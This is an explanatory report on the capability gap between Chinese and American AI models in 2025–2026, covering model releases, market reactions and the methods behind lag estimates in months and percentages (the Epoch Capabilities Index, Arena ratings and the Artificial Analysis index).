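# How far Chinese AI models trail the frontier, and how other governments have responded

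## The developers and their models, 2025 to 2026

A few companies in the United States and China make most of the world's strongest AI models. American companies led throughout 2025 and 2026, while Chinese companies drew closer. Estimates of the gap vary considerably with the method used. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did the most to change how outsiders saw the competition. Technology shares fell sharply within about a week of each launch, and K3 in particular drew the attention of governments.

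### Parameters, benchmarks and open weights

The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model stores what it learns in its parameters, numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training to improve the output. *美 턱밑까지 추격한 中 AI…'키미 쇼크'에 韓도 프론티어 AI 승부수* (오, 심 and 윤, 2026), an article from the Korean news agency Newsis, compares parameters to the synapses of a brain and explains that a model with more of them can generally learn more complex patterns. Larger models also cost more to train and run, and a well-trained small model can outperform a badly trained large one.

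Engineers reduce running costs with a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). Developers who use this design therefore tend to give two sizes, the total parameter count and the much smaller number active at any moment.

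A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In 2026, models sometimes lost that status within months. People mostly use benchmarks to decide which models qualify. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run benchmarks on their own models and publish the results on launch day, so much of what the public hears about a new model in its first week comes from the company selling it.

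An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor use, block requests or withdraw the model. A developer that releases open weights permanently gives up that control, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Kimi K3's open weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Moonshot AI recommends running the model on linked systems of 64 or more specialised AI chips. That is practical for a company, university or ministry with a data centre, but for hardly anyone at home. Open weights can also carry conditions. Moonshot's licence for its earlier K2 model required any business with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to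 display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its product.

### The companies

DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became the best-known Chinese developer with its R1 model. By September 2026 it was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, after a funding round that valued it at about $74 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*). Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. One of its backers is Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which also competes with it through its own Qwen models. Z.ai, still often called by its older name, Zhipu, makes the GLM series. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and develops the video generator Seedance. MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, launched the newest Chinese flagship model in December 2026.

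Among American developers, Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI also had frontier models by September 2026.

Most Chinese flagship models are open-weight and the American flagships are closed, though OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller models. Chinese developers sometimes launch a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot sold access to K3 through its own service for eleven days before it published the weights, and MiniMax planned to wait some weeks before publishing those of its latest model. Until the weights are published, outside testers have to use the developer's own service.

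American developers are also more secretive about size. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count or architecture of Claude Fable 5, its main public model in the summer of 2026. When Chinese companies claimed to have the world's largest models that summer, they meant the largest models whose size was publicly known.

### The releases in order

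"Release" can mean anything from a trial for a few dozen organisations to a file that anyone can copy. The last column below records the type of release.

| Date | Model | Developer | What was on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open weights; 671 billion parameters |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open weights; 1 trillion parameters |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected partners only |
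| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, including V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Preview; final V4 Pro still to come on 31 July |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed; open to the public |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Public launch |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed; limited preview, general access on 9 July |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion parameters; weights on 27 July |
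| 19 July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Preview; 2.4 trillion parameters |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Public launch |
| Early September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion parameters |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Further-trained K3; weights in early November |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed; open to the public |
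| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | MiniMax | 2.74 trillion parameters; weights to follow |

Claude Mythos Preview stands out from the other models for its skill at computer security. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described it as a general-purpose model that can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, let an outsider crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

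Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described as the first Mythos-class model on general sale. Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic released a companion model without those filters, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners.

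Fable 5 launched 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The date assigned to the American frontier therefore depends on whether a model counts from the day about fifty organisations could use it or from the day everybody could. The same question applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the gap was shorter. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), and general access followed on 9 July (Polinder, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*, 2026).

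Kimi K3 arrived one week later. It had nearly three times the parameters of Kimi K2 Thinking, which TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* put at 1 trillion in total and 32 billion active. Moonshot said K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" and named Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the two ahead. Three days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and ranked it behind only Fable 5. 오 and colleagues point out that Alibaba published no benchmark figures with that claim, so at the time outsiders had only the company's word for it.

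DeepSeek's V4 had been in preview since April, and on 31 July the company was still describing the official version of V4 Pro as coming soon, according to *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In September it released V4.1-Flash, which has about a fifth of K3's parameters and activates as few as 8 to 16 billion of them at a time. Peng nonetheless calls it DeepSeek's new flagship, so parameter counts are a poor guide to which Chinese developer is ahead.

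Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was no larger than K3. Developers first train a language model at length on general text, then post-train it, which means having it practise particular kinds of task and rewarding good results. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as K3 with much more post-training. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights on 5 November.

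By then the American models that K3 had trailed in July were no longer the newest. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI had reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a mathematics benchmark. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) also listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the competition. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 17 days after Moonshot's launch.

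As of early December 2026, the latest Chinese flagship is MiniMax M4, which MiniMax launched on 3 December (刘, 2026, *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*). The company says the model has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active, and places it at the front of Chinese and open-weight models, a narrower claim than parity with American models. MiniMax planned to release the weights some weeks later, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

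### How markets and governments reacted

R1 was the first Chinese model to move global stock markets. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes its effect to cost, because DeepSeek's model could challenge American models and was cheaper. Shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, fell about 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need ever more of its chips. That assumption looked weaker if a Chinese company with restricted access to those chips could come close to the frontier.

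A similar fall followed the launch of Kimi K3. On 17 July 2026, the day after the launch, shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, dropped 7%, although it had just announced a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group whose shares many investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI's, dropped 9%. Apple briefly overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. 오 and colleagues take these figures from Fortune and liken the episode to the "DeepSeek shock" of the year before. It is impossible to tell from one day's prices how much of the fall K3 caused. Nvidia had held the top place until then, eighteen months after R1, which suggests that investors had largely got over the first scare.

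Price was again part of the worry. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5. A customer willing to accept a slightly less capable model could pay 30% as much per token, or download the weights and run the model in-house. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'* (Liu, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, describes renewed doubt about whether American companies' vast spending on data centres made sense. The analysts in the report still expected demand for computing power to keep rising, which is plausible if cheaper models lead people to use them more.

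Mythos Preview had given governments another reason to care three months earlier. Anthropic warned in April that other developers, including some less careful about safety, would soon have models with hacking skills comparable to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic limited access to its model to approved partners, but that works only for a closed model. If an open-weight model reached the same level, attackers could download it and train away any restraints its developer had built in. Moonshot seems to have recognized this risk by October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related training data from the model before releasing the weights.

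The Chinese government was also concerned about American models. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. The South Korean government feared dependence on foreign AI, and its science minister cited K3 within four days of the model's launch.

Policymakers in Washington had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. K3 made that lead look much shorter, and some people in Silicon Valley began to speak of weeks. The Axios headline went further than Moonshot, which conceded that two American models were better. But when K3 appeared, one of those models had been on general sale for only five weeks and the other for one, and officials who had planned around a gap of most of a year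 had to ask how it had been measured.

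## How a lag in months is calculated

To calculate a lag in months, an analyst has to score every model on one scale, date each one, and decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. Estimates for Kimi K3 range from just over one month to eleven, depending on those choices. Most of the estimates below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research group Epoch AI maintains.

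### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can measure several years of progress. Once the best models score close to 100% on it, which often happens within months, it cannot distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Nearly all older models score zero on a benchmark hard enough for the newest ones. Testers also run different models on different benchmarks, so many pairs of models have no test in common.

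*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The method uses the scores to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty.

In the ECI, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

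σ(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, but the curve flattens near the top, so each further point of capability adds less and less to the score.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gap of ten percentage points can therefore reflect a large or small difference in capability, depending on the benchmark and on how close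 the scores are to the top.

Epoch estimates C, D and a for all models and benchmarks at once by finding the values that come closest to reproducing a table of observed scores. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. If models X and Y were tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, the fit can place X and Z on the same scale even though they share no benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about when a model came out, who made it or how much computing power went into it, so the steady rise of the best scores over time is a finding from the data, not an assumption of the method.

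The equation does not fix the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding ten to every C and D changes no prediction, since only the difference between them matters. Epoch fixes both by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale has no maximum, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

In November 2026 Epoch changed how it does the fitting. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified error ranges as a main reason. The new fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes their average with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. Within a week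 Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to how the new method handles perfect scores. Epoch lowers them to 99.9% before fitting because the formula can never produce exactly 100%. On an S-shaped curve, 99.9% is far from 99.99%, so the choice of cutoff affects the scores, most of all for the strongest models.

The ECI applies item response theory more loosely than examiners do. Examiners use answers to individual questions, but Epoch uses each model's average score on a whole benchmark because developers often publish nothing more detailed. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight in the index without adding information.

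They also concede that no single number can describe a model fully. Claude models did better than their overall capability scores predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. But the index seems to track real differences in capability. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. ECI-style scores accounted for 85% of the variation in those estimates on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

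### Looking back and looking ahead

A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is the time from the release of the leader's current best model until the follower matches it. People who say "six months behind" usually mean the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag can only be forecast until the follower matches that model, after which it can be measured.

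That record can be worked out from a table of scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The list below pairs each American model that set a new high with the first Chinese model to match or beat its score. It leaves out o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which each raised the top score by less than half a point.

| American record-holder | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Release | Months |
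|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
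| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | None in the September data | – | – |

The seven completed waits average 6.7 months. Small differences in score can change a wait by months. Qwen3-235B Thinking beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If a match required a lead of at least one point, the first model to qualify would be Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and the wait would be 7.2 months instead of 3.8.

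The two kinds of lag can differ for a single release, such as Kimi K2.5. It matched o3 9.4 months after o3 came out. But it scored somewhat higher than o3, between o3-pro and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 7.6 and 5.7 months before K2.5. Its backward-looking lag at release was therefore six or seven months.

Scores rise in jumps as developers release new models, so a follower's score almost never exactly matches a past leader's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis of Kimi K3 on the Substack newsletter scaling01, describes four ways to estimate the lag. An analyst can count from the last leader that scored below the follower, which overstates the lag, or from the first leader that scored above it, which understates it. An analyst can also interpolate a date between those two releases, assuming that the frontier rose evenly between them, or fit a line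 through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The article favors fitted lines because they treat both countries alike and reflect the longer trend. However, a straight line hides any sudden change of pace.

### Kimi K3, step by step

When the scaling01 article appeared in July, Epoch had tested K3 on only some of its benchmarks. The author combined those results with Moonshot's own and calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5. This put K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. Interpolating between the two models gave a lag of 5.3 months, because K3's score was so close to that of GPT-5.3 Codex. Fitted lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

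Epoch's own score for K3 in the September table is higher, at 157.3. Other models' scores had also shifted by then, and K3 still falls between the same two models.

| Way of calculating K3's lag | Preliminary score, 155.5 | Epoch's score, 157.3 |
|---|---|---|
| From the last leader below K3 | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| From the first leader above K3 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Interpolating between the two | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
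| From fitted trend lines | 6.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Points behind Fable 5, divided by 14 a year | 3.9 months | 4.4 months |

The July article compared an American trend line with a Chinese one, whereas the figure of 5.1 months compares K3's own score with Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, which passed 157.3 around 10 February 2026.

The last row uses a popular shortcut, which divides the gap in ECI scores by the rate at which the best score rises. That rate has been about 14 points a year since September 2024. In July, Fable 5 scored 160, 4.5 points above K3's preliminary score, and the frontier gains that much in about four months. In September the difference was 5.2 points. The shortcut underestimates the lag because it ignores the time since the leader's release. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, and American developers had presumably made further progress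 by then.

With Epoch's score, every method puts K3 between four and five and a half months behind the frontier at its launch. The uncertainty in the score is much larger than the differences between methods. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier line passed the lower figure in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so the interval corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months. That range does not include the uncertainty in the frontier line.

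K3 was a large step up from Moonshot's previous models, but it may not have departed from the Chinese trend. *On Kimi K3*, another newsletter article, notes that its preliminary ECI fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. Epoch's later score is nearly two points higher, which would put K3 slightly above the July line but within the margin of error.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Epoch had no score for the model, but Anthropic had published one on its own version of the index, which scaling01 converted to about 161 on Epoch's scale, with a range of 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model. Uncertainty in the Chinese line alone gives a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai are steeper than the national line and give lags of 8.6 and 8.8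 months.

If two countries' models improved along parallel lines, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags would be the same. The forward-looking lag is longer here partly because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the American trend when it appeared, and partly because the Chinese line rises more slowly. Eleven months would be longer than any wait in the first table above. This estimate depends on Chinese developers continuing at their past pace, which had just produced a six-point gain from Moonshot's April model to K3.

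### Epoch's averages

The backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops, so a figure taken on launch day makes the follower look closer than it usually is. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag on Epoch's scores was 7.1 months. K3's release the next day cut it to 4.4 months.

To even this out, Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day and takes the average. For each day, it finds the best Chinese model available and the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, and the shortest was four months.

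Applying the same rule to Epoch's September scores gives an average lag of about six months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.8 months. That is perhaps a month shorter than the earlier average. The change is much smaller than K3's reception suggested, and it could easily disappear if Epoch revised a few scores.

The one-point allowance is a judgement call, and it affects the lag calculated for K3. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 1.2 points more than K3, so it counts as better, and the lag on launch day is 4.4 months. With an allowance of 1.25 points, the two models would count as level, and the lag would fall to 2.8 months, because OpenAI did not release the next record-setting model until late April.

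Epoch has made a similar calculation for open-weight and closed models. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The leading open-weight models in that 2026 period, such as Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, were Chinese, so the four-month figure is close to a second estimate of the Chinese lag. K3 came out too late to be included.

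The four-month lag is shorter than the estimates of six or seven months mostly because it uses a more generous definition of a match. Epoch repeatedly redrew its benchmark scores at random and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials, so a model had caught up unless it was clearly worse. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

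### Unreleased models and early dates

Both of Epoch's averages count only models that outsiders can test, and date them from release. American developers do not always release their best models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, and Epoch gives this as one reason its open–closed estimate may be too low. The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which was three months older than K3 and, on scaling01's estimate, several points better. It does not affect K3's backward-looking lag, however, because publicly available American models had passed K3's level before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

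The lag of a later Chinese model that scored 161 would depend on the date used for when American developers reached that score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached it on general release on 23 April 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its employees had been using a version since 24 February. An analyst could defend any of these three dates, and the choice would change the lag by up to two months.

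The choice of starting date makes a bigger difference for OpenAI's o3. Epoch's data for the US–China comparison list it as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 matched it 13.2 months after publication, or 9.4 months after release. The longer figure may overstate K2.5's lag, since a developer can keep improving a model before release, and the December version of o3 may have been weaker.

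Completion dates would be the fairest basis for comparison, but developers seldom publish them. American and Chinese companies both finish their models some time before launch, and using release dates would not distort the lag if that delay were the same in both countries. The scaling01 article argues that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the true lag. The extra month is a guess, but it is plausible that the true lag is longer than release dates suggest.

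### Changes of pace, and the choice of benchmarks

A lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. K3's shortfall of 5.2 points would have been a lag of ten months at 6 points a year. A follower can therefore fall further behind in capability while its lag in months gets shorter.

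The date and size of the speed-up are less certain than those two rates suggest. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, some months before reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to the same month. But when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine how much one ECI point is worth, as they do with IQ, so the apparent speed-up may come partly from how capability is measured.

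This objection applies to trend lines and to dividing points by an annual rate, since both assume that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. The method of neighbours avoids it by using only the order of the models and their release dates, as when it places K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. For a single model, the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is therefore more reliable, provided the order is right.

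Which model is ahead depends on the benchmark. K3 ranked first when people compared web-page code written by different models, so it had no lag on that measure. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. According to the scaling01 article, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which makes its lag in mathematics at least seven months. The same article calculates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months from the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to programming and tasks that models perform as agents.

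American models are also stronger in some subjects than in others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. The frontier model and its date may therefore differ by subject.

Epoch thinks public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models. These models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. If the public scores are inflated in this way, the true Chinese lag is longer than the lag calculated from ECI scores.

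Early scores are also provisional. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch's spring 2026 data and 152.6 in September's. A revision of that size equals about two months of progress at the present pace, so a lag calculated in the first days after a launch is unreliable to the nearest month.

### After GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2

Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch's September trend line gave an expected score of about 168 for that week, and the 90% range for the next record-holder ended at about 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. One model is too little evidence that progress has sped up again, as Bogaart and colleagues point out.

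They gave no new figure for the Chinese lag. The backward-looking lag did not change when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, because it depends on when American models passed K3's level, and that date was already past. But the distance still to cover increased sharply. From DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year. At that pace, starting from K3, a Chinese model would reach 174 in December 2027, 13 months after Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, it would get there 11 months after Fable 5.2. This rough arithmetic treats scores from before and after Epoch's change of method as equivalent.

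Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so the backward-looking lag then depended on how much better that model was than K3. Under Epoch's rule, a score between 158 and 160 on the September scale would have put K3.1 Pro six months behind at launch, and a score of 161 would have put it four and a half months behind. If no Chinese developer had improved on K3 by 9 November, the lag would have grown to 8.2 months.

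## Leaderboards and percentage gaps

News reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage more often than in months. Those published in 2026 gave figures from 2.7% to about 15%, and many headlines said China had nearly caught up. Each figure compares two models' scores on some scale, so it depends on how the scale works as well as the models.

### Arena ratings and the Stanford figure

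The 2.7% comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). The report describes the performance gap as "effectively closed". Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that China had nearly closed the gap, and Caixin Global ran a similar headline, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

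Stanford HAI took its scores from Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

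Only the difference has a meaning. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point lead, the American model should be preferred by voters about 55.6% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but cut the percentage gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. Arena's scale, like the ECI's, has no natural zero, so the percentage gap is almost useless for comparing the models.

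Expressing a lead as a percentage also makes large differences look small. In May 2023 GPT-4 was 174 points ahead of Vicuna-13B, then the best open-weight model. A lead of that size means winning about 73% of votes, but the percentage gap is only 15.2%.

The gap that Stanford HAI called closed was 39 points in March 2026. It had been narrower in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1. The 39-point gap was also larger than the 22 points separating the best models of the four leading American companies.

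Stanford HAI still has a reasonable case. American models were far ahead in 2023, but the gap has stayed small since early 2025. Visitors to the leaderboard ask their own questions, so developers cannot train their models on a fixed set of answers. If people who do not know which model they are using choose the Chinese one 44% of the time, the decision for everyday purposes may well come down to cost or reliability, as the institute argues.

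An Arena vote records only which answer the voter preferred. Two models of very different ability can both handle an easy question, and on a hard one the voter may not know which answer is right. Stanford HAI also cites work by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Developers may be able to test several variants of a model privately, and training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena.

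### The Artificial Analysis index

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own benchmarks and combines the results into a weighted average from 0 to 100. In the version it used in July 2026, office work, command-line tasks and simulated banking support made up half the total. The other half covered expert-level questions, factual knowledge, scientific programming, physics and long documents.

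Some of these tests produce ratings, which Artificial Analysis has to convert to percentages, and the range it uses affects the index. For AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, it now subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) noted that the top three models came from three different companies and were only three points apart. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reported this as a Chinese lead over OpenAI.

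The two sets of scores are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised the index twice in September. Artificial Analysis announced that the original K3 scored 44 on the new version, 13 points lower than in July. K3.1 Pro had therefore improved on K3 by 11 points, although its score was two points below K3's July score.

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index again four days after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which made the October scores out of date. The new version 5 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46 and GPT-6 Astra's rose to 57, turning a two-point Chinese lead into an eleven-point deficit.

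The table shows three pairs of models across successive revisions. The May scores come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the older table.

| Revision | American model | Chinese model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8: 61 to 56 | Kimi K2.6: 54 to 43 | 7 | 13 |
| 4.1 to 4.3, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 to 50 | Kimi K3: 57 to 44 | 3 | 6 |
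| 4.3 to 5, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 to 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 to 46 | 3 | 12 |

The gap nearly doubled or grew by more for all three pairs when the tests changed. One reason is that Artificial Analysis revises the index when the leading models' scores start to bunch near the top of the old tests. When it introduced version 4 in January, the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. Harder tests spread the scores out again, so the gap tends to look smallest just before a revision.

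Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro remains at 46. Moonshot's best model trailed the leader's score by 5% in July, 21% in late October and 29% in November. At least the last increase reflects a better American model, since the tests were essentially the same. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index, on a continuous scale, to track progress over time.

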